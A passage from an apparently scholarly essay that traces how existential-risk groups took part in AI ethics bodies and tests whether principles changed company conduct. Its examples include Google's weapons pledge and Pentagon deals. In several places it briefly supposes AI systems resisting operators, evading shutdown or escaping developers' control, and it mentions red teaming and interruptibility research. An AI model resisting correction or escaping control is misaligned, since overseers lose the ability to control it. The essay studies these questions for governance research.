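Places on the European Commission's expert group were harder to get. The Commission chose its 52 members from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. The article introduced Tallinn as a founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa and an early investor in DeepMind. He had also co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute, according to the institute's *Jaan Tallinn*. The Commission may have chosen him more for his business career than for his philanthropy.

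No published account describes what Tallinn argued, so it is unclear whether he was responsible for the footnote on long-term risks in the final guidelines. It is the kind of compromise he might have sought, but Metzinger was the member who defended that section to reporters.

CSER also took part from outside the group, which invited comments on its draft between 18 December 2018 and 1 February 2019. Avin and Belfield, two CSER researchers, sent detailed advice. They praised the draft and argued that robustness and safety should remain separate items on the list of requirements. They compared AI to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy if it were unreliable, easy to attack or dangerous to its users.

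Avin and Belfield then suggested methods that they said the draft did not mention. They took most of these from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report that both had helped to write, which considered how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI within five years. The suggestions included:

- "red teaming", in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does;
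- formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program behaves as its designers intended, which other researchers had already achieved for a compiler and the core of an operating system;
- assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, and sharing the most dangerous results only with trusted parties;
- protecting employees who report concerns to outsiders;
- monitoring the hardware, data, code and skilled people that AI development needs, as inspectors monitor nuclear material.

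They also suggested that companies could give customers access to a model without giving them the model itself. A company that sells image recognition through its own servers can see each request, limit how many a customer makes and cut off anyone who breaks the terms. It loses this control once it publishes the model as a file, because anyone can copy the file and run it privately. The control is mildly useful for an image classifier but would be far more important for a system that could help somebody make a weapon. A regulator could set up the arrangement for image classifiers before the more dangerous systems existed.

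The advice does not argue from AGI or extinction, although it came from a centre that studies existential risk and the draft's contested section on long-term concerns was open for comment. Avin and Belfield instead proposed measures that the other members could support without any view on superintelligence. They also quoted the EU's own Coordinated Plan on AI, which had already called for work on preventing the malicious use of AI. This was probably a sensible way to get a hearing, but it left the disputed section without support from the organisation best placed to defend it.

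The results were mixed. Avin and Belfield had asked for robustness and safety to be kept separate from the other requirements and from each other, but the group merged the two into a single requirement. The final guidelines suggest red-team testing and rewards for outsiders who find faults, and they call for protection for whistle-blowers. They contain no scheme for monitoring hardware or reviewing research before publication.

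CSER's advice may not be the reason the two suggestions got in. The group received more than 500 comments, and red teaming was already common practice in computer security. If only one comment in a hundred had recommended it, CSER would have been one of about five sources, and members from technology companies could have proposed it without reading any of them. On the day of publication, CSER itself reported only that its researchers had "contributed advice".

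### Where governments chose the members

According to the OECD, its expert group had 55 members: 33 came through governments or the European Commission, nine represented business, trade unions, civil society or technical bodies with a standing relationship to the OECD, and 13 were invited experts. Members had to be nominated or invited, and no existential-risk organisation is on the list. But the invited experts included Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics team. OpenAI had already published its Charter, so at least one member came from an organisation that had made written commitments about AGI.

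Some members had also come across the concern before. Cyrus Hodes, who advised the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, had been on the IEEE's general principles committee with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin. Konstantinos Karachalios ran the IEEE's standards association. According to the transmission account, contacts like these should matter later, but the 2019 text mentions neither AGI nor loss of control. Meeting people who worry about a subject may have very little effect on someone whose job is to represent a ministry or a standards body.

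The United Nations was more welcoming to outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*, the UN invited the institute to "co-champion" the work on AI in the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. Its partners were the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, the UN data project Global Pulse and the office of a special adviser. They recommended an advisory body on global AI cooperation, with members from different sectors.

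The body was to build countries' capacity to develop and use AI, make international discussions more representative, and use AI to support the UN's development goals. None of these aims is about catastrophe. A reader could not have worked out the institute's purpose from the recommendation, and Avin and Belfield's advice likewise gives little sign of what their centre was for.

The roadmap of 2020 included the proposal, and the UN formed the body in October 2023, according to the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*. Tallinn became a member. This is the clearest institutional result in the table, though the institute was one of six partners and its own account is the main source for its part. It is also uncertain whether the proposal led to the body, because the UN acted three years later, only after chatbots and public warnings had made AI a subject for heads of government.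 It might have set up a similar body without the proposal.

Existential-risk organisations generally had the most freedom to write where volunteers drafted the text and no government had to agree to it. They had less where governments or the Commission chose the members of the drafting group. This helps to explain why the texts that discuss superintelligence most fully had so little official standing.

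### The Partnership on AI

Existential-risk organisations could meet the companies most directly through the Partnership on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched it on 28 September 2016 as a non-profit to "advance public understanding" of AI (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). Its other stated aims were to develop best practices and provide a platform for discussion.

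The Future of Life Institute covered the launch in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016), but the objectives the article quoted from the press release are about best practice, public understanding and spreading the benefits of AI. The institute had some reason for optimism, since its scientific advisory board included Francesca Rossi, who represented IBM, and Bostrom, who called it "encouraging" that industry had created such a forum. Bostrom's published comment on the launch refers to transformative effects over the coming decades but doesn't mention superintelligence or control.

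#### Tenets and members

In the sixth of its founding tenets, the Partnership on AI promised to protect privacy, to respect everyone whom advances in AI may affect, and to keep researchers socially responsible. It also promised to make AI "robust, reliable, trustworthy" and to keep it operating "within secure constraints", and it opposed uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. "Secure constraints" could mean a closed environment for a superintelligence or a fence around a warehouse robot. Without some sign that the founders had advanced AI in mind, the phrase is poor evidence that concern about catastrophic risk passed into the tenets.

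In early 2017, Neowin's *Apple formally joins Partnership on AI* listed the twelve directors of the partnership's first full board. Six came from the companies and six from elsewhere, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation. None represented an existential-risk organisation. Dario Amodei, who represented OpenAI, came closest because he was first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

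In May 2017 the Partnership on AI announced 22 new partners, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre closely connected with CSER. Another 21 joined in October, bringing the total to 53. The October group included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Two of the 53 partners, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, were existential-risk organisations in the strict sense. The number rises to four if the Leverhulme Centre and the Center for Human-Compatible AI count. An undated partner list includes all four but neither the Machine Intelligence Research Institute nor CSER. It also omits Google and Facebook, both founders, so it may be incomplete.

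#### Safety-critical AI

The Partnership organised its work around seven themes, which the research institute Data & Society (2017) listed when it joined: safety-critical AI, fairness and accountability, collaboration between people and AI, labour and the economy, social influence, social good, and special initiatives. The Future of Humanity Institute said it would concentrate on safety-critical AI, and Bostrom welcomed the chance to expand its collaborations on AI safety with industry and non-profits. Under that theme, the Partnership required AI that replaces human decisions to be safe, trustworthy and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people it affects, which is close to what alignment researchers were working on.

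The institute also said that it had already worked with DeepMind on AI systems that do not avoid or interfere with human interruption. This is a form of the corrigibility problem described in the IEEE's AGI chapter. The collaboration shows that a company and an existential-risk organisation could do serious technical work together, but the Partnership can't take credit for it because it predates the institute's membership.

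The Partnership's own staff produced some relevant research. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a test for negative side effects, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They used a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread and destroy a distant pattern. A program earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers separately measured how much it damaged the others. The programs they trained performed the tasks well but caused large side effects.

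A program that does its task well and disregards everything else is a small, harmless version of what Bostrom feared. But the researchers intended SafeLife as a baseline for later work, and the member companies were free to use the test or ignore it.

In November 2020 the Partnership announced the AI Incident Database, according to the online encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI*. The database collects cases to help identify and assess harm from AI, much as aviation regulators learn from crashes and near misses. This method suits harms that happen often enough to leave a record, such as those caused by a faulty driver-assistance system or a biased recruitment tool. It can't record an extinction, but it could record the smaller failures that might come first, such as a system getting around its operators' restrictions.

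Safety-critical AI seems to have been less prominent in the Partnership's public statements than in its list of themes. Lyons, its first executive director, gave the effect on jobs, entrenched bias and privacy as examples of the important questions that AI raises. These were reasonable examples for an audience interested in present policy, but the Future of Humanity Institute had little special to contribute on any of them.

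#### Why Access Now left

The campaign group Access Now joined the Partnership in 2019 with modest expectations. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. One of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, was already on the European expert group.

Access Now resigned about a year later, in October 2020. In its letter, it praised the conversations but said that civil society's role was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically. It also said members' views differed so widely that the Partnership's publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted red lines and a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it accepted that the Partnership could never adopt that position.

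The letter contains nothing about catastrophic risk, but two of its complaints matter for organisations that worry about it. If the companies did not change their conduct for a campaign group with a concrete demand about a product already on sale, they had even less reason to do so for a research institute concerned about products that did not yet exist. But the institute's requests would have cost them much less, because a company can support research on systems that accept interruption without losing any sales.

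The complaint about differing views is harder to set aside. A forum that publishes only what nearly all its members can accept will tend to avoid whatever divides them. IBM, one of the founders, had dismissed the idea that its systems would become independent agents, while the Future of Humanity Institute existed partly because its staff thought something like that was possible. Both could work in the Partnership for years without settling or even discussing that disagreement.

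### Allies and the price of a quiet tone

The participants were fairly open about wanting to build relationships. Stephen Cave, director of the Leverhulme Centre, hoped that joining the Partnership would bring "new allies and opportunities", according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence joins international coalition*. Bostrom also spoke of collaborations.

They also wanted a calmer public discussion. Avin and Belfield recommended "nuanced narratives" to the European group, and criticised stories of both a robot apocalypse and automation making everybody rich. They suggested describing AI as "dual-use", meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications. The IEEE's initiative had begun with a similar aim, according to Newman's slides.

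Calling AI "dual-use" could lead officials to a familiar kind of rule, because they already had agencies and procedures for dual-use technologies such as nuclear materials and pathogens. It also protected the researchers' credibility at a time when, according to Klöver and Fanta, two well-known ethicists were ready to leave the European group over its long-term section.

But "dual-use" describes a danger that comes from the people who use a technology, whereas the danger in Bostrom's argument comes from the system itself, even if everyone who handles it means well. A rule that keeps models away from terrorists would do nothing about a model that resists its operators. Some of Avin and Belfield's proposals would help with both problems, since a red team can look for deception as well as security holes, but only if it is told to.

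Stix and Maas later warned about vague agreements of this kind. Ethicists could conclude that existential-risk researchers had turned to ordinary concerns, and officials might never hear the original argument. Wagner's criticism of ethics as an escape from regulation suggests that a company could also cite the respected research institutes in the Partnership as evidence that it took safety seriously, whether or not it had acted on their advice. None of the membership records shows a company using the institutes in this way to resist a rule on catastrophic risk.

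Discussing catastrophic risk more openly would not necessarily have worked better. The IEEE's AGI chapter drew openly on Bostrom's arguments and did not appear in the First Edition, while Avin and Belfield kept quiet about superintelligence and may have got two practical measures into the European guidelines. Those measures were also modest and already familiar to engineers, so the difference in outcome may reflect how easy the proposals were to accept as much as their tone.

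### Turning promises into claims that outsiders can check

Some of the same people next tried to address critics' complaint that nobody could tell whether a company kept its principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage (by then at OpenAI), Avin, Belfield and dozens of co-authors from universities, companies and research institutes examined "mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims". They acknowledged that many developers had published principles, but pointed out that these were not binding and that outsiders were often badly placed to judge whether a developer followed them.

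A claim is verifiable in their sense if people can use evidence and arguments to assess whether it is true. "We avoid unfair bias" hardly qualifies, because it states no measure. A lender could claim instead that its model wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants in either of two groups. An auditor could test this by running the model on past applicants who had repaid their loans, 2,000 from each group. If it rejected 90 people in one group (4.5 per cent) and 130 in the other (6.5 per cent), the claim would look false, and the lender would have to explain itself or change the model.

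The 2020 report covers ten institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. The institutional ones are third-party audits, red team exercises, payments to people who discover bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents. The software mechanisms are records that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did, methods for interpreting its behaviour, and techniques that protect privacy during training. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips for AI, precise measurement of a project's computing power, and more computing power for academics, who otherwise can't test companies' claims about large systems.

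Measuring computing power has the most obvious bearing on catastrophic risk. Suppose two laboratories agree to seek outside review before training any system above a certain size. Each would benefit from cheating if the other complied, and each would fear that the other was cheating. If neither can observe the other's training runs, the agreement depends entirely on trust. Reliable measurements would let each check the other's compliance. As a first step, the co-authors recommended that at least one laboratory measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. The questions they hoped to make answerable included whether a developer could verify that its competitors would not cut corners.

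This work might also help fill a gap in OpenAI's Charter, which left OpenAI to judge whether a rival project deserved its help. If the rival could prove what it was building and how carefully, outsiders could at least question that judgement.

The scheme still depends on developers making claims. If a laboratory promised nothing about loss of control, an auditor would have nothing to test on that subject, and the checks would cover its statements about fairness and privacy but not the larger danger. Some claims also could not be verified in 2020. An auditor could count wrongly rejected loan applicants, but had no accepted test for whether a future system would let its operators switch it off.

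Much of the 2020 list, including red teaming, secure hardware and privacy-preserving training, had already appeared in Avin and Belfield's advice to the European group, and much of that advice came from the malicious-use report of 2018. The three documents appeared within three years and had overlapping authors, and their proposals became more specific about who should do what. The transmission account depends on traceable continuity of this kind. But the researchers spread these ideas through their own publications, and the European group was one of several audiences. They would probably have written the 2020 report even if the Commission had never asked for principles, though they would have had fewer broken or untestable promises to criticise.

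## Whether principles changed what people and companies did

Brundage and his colleagues pointed out that outsiders in 2020 could seldom check whether a company kept its principles. Individuals were easier to study, and in 2018 a small research group tested whether reading a code of ethics changes software developers' decisions.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and in 2018 revised it for the first time since 1992. The ACM describes the code as a "basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested that claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

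Each participant read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of the code. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to eleven short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers had adapted seven of the dilemmas from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of business students. Because a code isn't needed for easy choices, they preferred dilemmas on which people in a trial run had disagreed.

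Two of the dilemmas resembled recent scandals. In one, the developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work on at home, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had taken code home before leaving for Uber. In the other, the developer could write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen had done to pass emissions inspections.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. In the Waymo dilemma, 84 per cent of professionals in each group said they would stay late at the office (41 of the 49 who saw the code and 47 of the 56 who did not). In the Dieselgate dilemma, 21 of the 49 (about 43 per cent) and 21 of the 56 (about 38 per cent) chose option A. The published table doesn't explain the labels, but A must be the choice to write the software that cheats the test. Nineteen students recognised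 the scandal and none of them would have written the software, so at most 44 students could have chosen to write it, yet 47 chose B.

Chance could easily produce that five-point gap. With groups of this size, its margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the code could have reduced cheating by as much as 13 points or increased it by as much as 24. McNamara and colleagues acknowledged that a larger sample might have revealed an effect. They also corrected for running eleven tests, which reduces false alarms but makes a small real effect harder to detect.

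The experiment compared the code only with a general appeal to ethics, because the control group had just read that the company cared about ethics. Some of that group probably also knew the ACM code already, since 39 of the 105 professionals knew that it existed. The difference between the groups could therefore be small even if both the code and the general appeal did some good. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, and they may behave worse when a manager is waiting.

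The experiment may have underestimated one effect of codes. McNamara and colleagues say a benefit of codes is that they give an employee a reason to decline an unethical task. Participants answered a questionnaire alone and had nobody to refuse, so the experiment could not test whether a code helps someone in an argument with a superior.

McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. They had modelled their own study on one of those two, which tested business students. Their own result is good evidence that a code doesn't have a large effect on developers' stated choices, but weak evidence that it has none.

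Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more. Of the 44 students who did not mention Volkswagen's Dieselgate scandal, 12 would have written the cheating software, compared with none of the 19 who mentioned it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. McNamara and colleagues suggested that developers might make better decisions if they connected their choices with well-known cases. However, they asked about news stories after the dilemmas, so a student who had just agreed to write the software had a reason not to mention Volkswagen. Students who follow the news may also differ from other students in other ways.

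Most of the evidence about how companies put AI principles into practice consists of what their employees told researchers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two contained controlled experiments.

### The people companies hired to apply the principles

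Some large technology companies employed people to apply their principles. These employees tested products for bias, wrote documentation, trained colleagues and tried to persuade product teams to change their plans. Most of the job was persuasion, because they seldom had the authority to stop a release.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Smart and Christin interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had to build support for their own role inside the organisation. They concluded that companies' policies, practices and outcomes were "decoupled": a company could have a policy without the matching practice, or the practice without the matching outcome. One of the researchers, Smart, worked for Google.

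Ali and colleagues found that the workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and that ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Suppose a team's bonuses depend on launching within a twelve-week quarter. A two-week test for bias would take a sixth of the team's time, and if it prevented a scandal, the benefit would not show up in the team's metrics. Frequent reorganisation was another obstacle because teams lost what they had learned, according to *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024). Workers who raised concerns took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

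Others had reported similar problems earlier. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners at large companies and had to separate existing structures from those the interviewees only hoped for. Two of the four researchers worked for the Partnership on AI. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), drawing on earlier interviews, lists unaccountable decision-making and choosing projects haphazardly and reactively among the major obstacles. Vakkuri's team interviewed people at three Finnish healthcare startups. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the interviewees sometimes expressed ethical concerns but had no clear way of acting on them.

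Conditions improved. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in studies from 2019 to 2022 often saw no connection between their work and fairness or transparency, but those in later studies usually saw one. Companies also created specialised jobs and routines. The table shows what happened to the three tasks that researchers studied most often.

| Task | Studies up to 2022 | Studies from 2023 | Remaining problems |
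|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for bias | Rare, and often a reaction to a public incident | Some specialists have regular testing procedures | Staff misunderstand the measures, and some apply every measure in a toolkit without knowing what it means |
| Explaining what a model does | Staff improvised their own methods | Some organisations set explicit goals and audit them | Staff trust explanations that they have misread |
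| Documentation | Often missing, and seldom rewarded | Part of some employees' performance targets | Frequent changes to models leave records out of date, and the work can become a formality |

Despite the improvement, the main obstacle remained. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the most recent, mention that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Interviewees described understaffed teams, short deadlines that allowed only superficial checks, and managers who resisted anything that would delay a launch. More than 100 papers report that the available tools, policies and guidelines were too abstract to use in real projects. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations still struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies.

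Five of the nine people who wrote the review worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has an interest in evidence of progress. The review reports the lack of priority bluntly, though, and its evidence of progress comes mostly from comparing different groups of people in different years. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too thought that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Any such change could have come from principles, but also from new laws, newspaper coverage or the arrival of ChatGPT.

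### Google's principles under pressure

Google's case is unusually well documented because its employees argued with the company in public. When chief executive Sundar Pichai announced its AI principles in June 2018, he called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions, Digital Trends reported. That was a stronger claim than most issuers made, and outsiders could eventually test it.

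The best-known decision of that period, to let the Project Maven contract lapse, is poor evidence for Pichai's claim because it came before the principles. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees had signed a petition in April and dozens had resigned in May. Pichai also wrote that Google would continue to work with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

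The wording of Google's *AI Principles* left the company a good deal of discretion. The weapons pledge covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause or directly facilitate injury, and the document ends with a warning that the list of prohibited applications "may evolve". When judging whether a use might be harmful, Google also promised to consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. The pledge would cover a targeting system for a drone, but it is much harder to say whether it would cover a language model that an army uses for many tasks, including choosing targets.

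#### Nine days of outside advice

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on difficult questions under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Kent Walker, Google's senior lawyer, said the council would review the company's projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Four meetings were planned for that year, starting in April, along with a public report of the discussions. Walker's announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), did not give the council power to block a project or to see information that Google preferred to keep private.

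The eight members of Google's council included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, a mathematician, a former diplomat and Floridi. None came from an existential-risk organisation. The controversy was about another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Thousands of employees signed an open letter calling for her removal because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Acquisti resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

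The council collapsed because of a dispute over its membership, so its failure is weak evidence about whether outside advice can work. It does show how much the council depended on Google's goodwill, since Google had created it, chosen its members and set its agenda, and could end it by adding a note to a blog post. Google's employees influenced the company's conduct in both 2018 and 2019 without needing the principles.

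#### The pledge disappears

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including the pledge on weapons, which had lasted six years and eight months. The new principles cover innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration, according to Quartz. Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and conduct in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but the new principles don't forbid any specific use.

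Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by pointing to a global contest for leadership in AI. They thought that "democracies should lead in AI development", as *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported. Such a contest is a reason to drop any restraint that rivals do not share, including those on safety. Marchant had already given international competition as a reason why governments would not regulate AI.

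The pledge probably had some effect, since Google would have had little reason to attract bad publicity by deleting an empty phrase. It may have discouraged some contracts between 2018 and 2025, though outsiders can't see the proposals that a company never pursued. The deletion also gave the public warning that Google's policy had changed, nearly fifteen months before its most controversial military contract.

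On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement giving the Pentagon access to its AI models for classified work, for "any lawful government purpose". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarised the terms from a report by The Information, which relied on an unnamed source. According to these accounts, the contract says the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said the wording on intended use had no legal weight because ignoring it would not breach the contract.

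It is doubtful that the 2018 principles would have prevented the deal. Google's defenders could have said that the principal purpose of a general model is not to injure anyone, and the contract mentions human oversight, as the old principles mentioned "appropriate human direction and control". In both texts, "appropriate" leaves the reader to decide how much control is enough. Employees who opposed the deal could at least have quoted the old principles. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse, and Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reported that they appealed to the values on which the company was built. They argued that Google could not know how the military was using its models in classified work.

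The 2018 petition had more than 4,000 signatures, and Google gave up the contract. In 2026, Google signed on the day the letter arrived. The letter had fewer signatures, which may partly explain the different outcome, but so might a larger market for military AI and the competition that Hassabis had cited.

Two people who left the company have since criticised it. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, accuses powerful people and institutions of breaking their promises on AI ethics under pressure, and reports that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". Turner's account gives one side of a bitter dispute. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over current military contracts, not "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". Her case, like the petitions, suggests that employees are most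 willing to act on harms they can link to a particular customer.

### A company that refused

When Anthropic, an AI company led by Dario Amodei, faced a similar request, it wanted its contract to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026), the Pentagon held that it should be free to use AI for "all lawful uses". Anthropic did not give way and lost the deal in February 2026. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which led to an order to end defence dealings with it over AI, and Anthropic sued.

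Written limits therefore affected what a company sold, and outsiders could see what it lost as a result. But the limits were contract terms, not a principles document, so the case can't show that such documents work. It is more useful as a comparison with Google, which had also proposed conditions on surveillance and weapons, according to The Information. Both companies used similar words, but Anthropic insisted that the words bind the customer, while Google accepted a version that, on Bullock's reading, did not.

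The refusal also had advantages for Anthropic. More than 900 Google employees publicly urged Google to support Anthropic's limits, and that kind of reputation can help in hiring researchers. An observer can't tell how much of the decision came from conviction and how much from a calculation that the reputation was worth more than the contract. Either way, Anthropic's leaders were willing to lose business over a written limit, though they could later change their minds, as Google's did.

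### Procurement, training and law

Defenders of principles can reply that all these tests look for effects too soon. A published value might gradually influence what buyers ask suppliers, what engineers are taught and eventually what the law requires. For example, a bank that has adopted a principle on fairness might refuse to buy lending software without a report on error rates, and the supplier would then have to test for bias even if it had no principles of its own.

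There is some evidence for each of these channels. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies of leading firms that built ethical criteria into procurement and product development, and other studies in which practitioners first saw that ethics was important when their employer introduced a policy. In one of the more direct examples, Australian practitioners became aware of ethical issues partly through their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles. Customers who asked for explainable systems also helped the staff responsible for them get support from managers.

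Training has worked less well. More than 120 of the reviewed papers found that even the people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise it required. In one 2022 study, participants accepted that they should remove bias against women, but tried to do so by deleting the column that recorded sex. A short course could have prevented this mistake. Deleting the column usually fails because other information, such as occupation or shopping habits, can reveal a person's sex to the model.

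The legal channel has the most force, but its effects are the hardest to attribute to the principles. In four surveys that asked practitioners to rank ethical concerns, privacy consistently came first. If the principles had set those priorities, transparency or fairness would more likely have come first, because more of the documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed mention them than mention privacy. Privacy differs from the other two mainly in having a strong general law, the EU's data protection regulation. It applied from 2018, and European practitioners often cited it as the source of their awareness. Companies had also dealt with privacy for longer, so the law may not fully explain the ranking.

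According to Deng and colleagues, companies set up policies and roles in anticipation of regulation, and staff used the prospect of it to persuade managers to spend money. Principles might have helped if managers had read them as a sign that legislation was coming, which is how officials in London and Brussels presented theirs. But if Wagner and Mittelstadt were right that principles gave policymakers a reason to wait, the principles also weakened the expectation of regulation, through which their defenders expect them to work.

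Even legislation may change practice less than intended. Deng and colleagues compare the new ethics roles with personnel departments in the United States, which expanded in response to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague, so firms adopted formal procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of good conduct even where practices had not changed. An AI company with a review committee, a checklist and published principles could satisfy a vague law in the same way.

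The defence that principles work slowly is partly right about ordinary harms. By 2025 more people in more companies were testing for bias than in 2019, and principles probably contributed to that, along with law, customers and the press. But companies rarely put principles ahead of a launch date or a large contract when the two conflicted.

### What this means for harms the principles did not name

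Most of the documents named unfair bias, which had identifiable victims and gave journalists stories that ordinary readers could understand. Engineers had ways of measuring it, though they disagreed about which to use. Companies still gave work on bias low priority. In 2018, by contrast, no customer could complain about a laboratory's failure to prepare for losing control of a future system, no measure would have detected that failure, and few principles documents contained a sentence about it that an employee could quote. The principles could therefore have done almost nothing to restrain catastrophic risk directly.

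One weakness of the inference is that the two kinds of harm fall on different people. A biased lending model mostly hurts applicants, and the lender can ignore them unless a court or a newspaper intervenes. A system that escaped its developers' control might also hurt the developers, so a company could take that danger seriously without any principle requiring it. Before Google published its principles, Google DeepMind had worked with the Future of Humanity Institute on systems that accept interruption, which fits the separate-tracks account.

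Google's 2018 principles may have had a limited influence on its later work on severe AI risks. Their third objective was to follow "best practices in AI safety research", to test systems in constrained environments where appropriate, and to monitor them after release. On the day in 2025 when Google dropped its weapons pledge, it announced an update to its Frontier Safety Framework, according to Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*. The framework deals with severe risks from its most capable models. In its next annual report, Google (2026) described its work on such risks as "guided by our AI Principles". However, companies have good reason to present their policies as continuous, and no public record traces the framework to the 2018 objective.

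The principles' weakness could be evidence for or against displacement, depending on the mechanism. If the principles displaced concern about catastrophic risk by using up money and staff inside companies, the effect was probably small, because the ethics teams had little of either. It could still have mattered if the safety teams were just as small, since ten more people would double a team of ten. But the skills were different, and an expert on interviewing users could not simply have moved to research on systems that resist shutdown.

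If the principles worked by reassuring people outside the company, they could do so even if they were weak inside it. A minister who read Pichai's phrase about concrete standards in 2018 could not see how often product teams overruled their ethics staff, and people can trust a promise for years before anyone tests it. Mittelstadt's warning about false assurances applies more strongly to catastrophic risk, because the promise might be tested only once.

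The evidence also comes from the wrong companies for this purpose. Deng and colleagues mostly reviewed papers on older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score applicants, and they call for studies of frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Pressure to launch may be even stronger at those laboratories, but some of them employ many people who joined because they feared catastrophe and who might defend a written limit more stubbornly than a bank's staff would.

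If McNamara and colleagues were right that a well-known scandal such as Dieselgate influences developers more than a code does, staff working on loss of control were at a disadvantage in 2018. Staff working on bias could cite COMPAS, but those working on loss of control had no comparable case. Their best-known examples were thought experiments and small demonstrations, such as the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision.

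## Whether attention to ethics crowded out attention to catastrophe

The displacement account requires that journalists, voters, researchers or funders, and not only companies' ethics teams, gave less attention to catastrophe as the principles multiplied. Testing it would take yearly measures of attention to both subjects from 2014 to 2021, but most existing measures cover only the beginning or end of that period.

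### What newspapers covered

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to such a series for the press. They collected the more than three million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016 and kept about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance to AI and its optimism, and marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed. For each year, Fast and Horvitz calculated the percentage of articles about AI that expressed each fear at least once.

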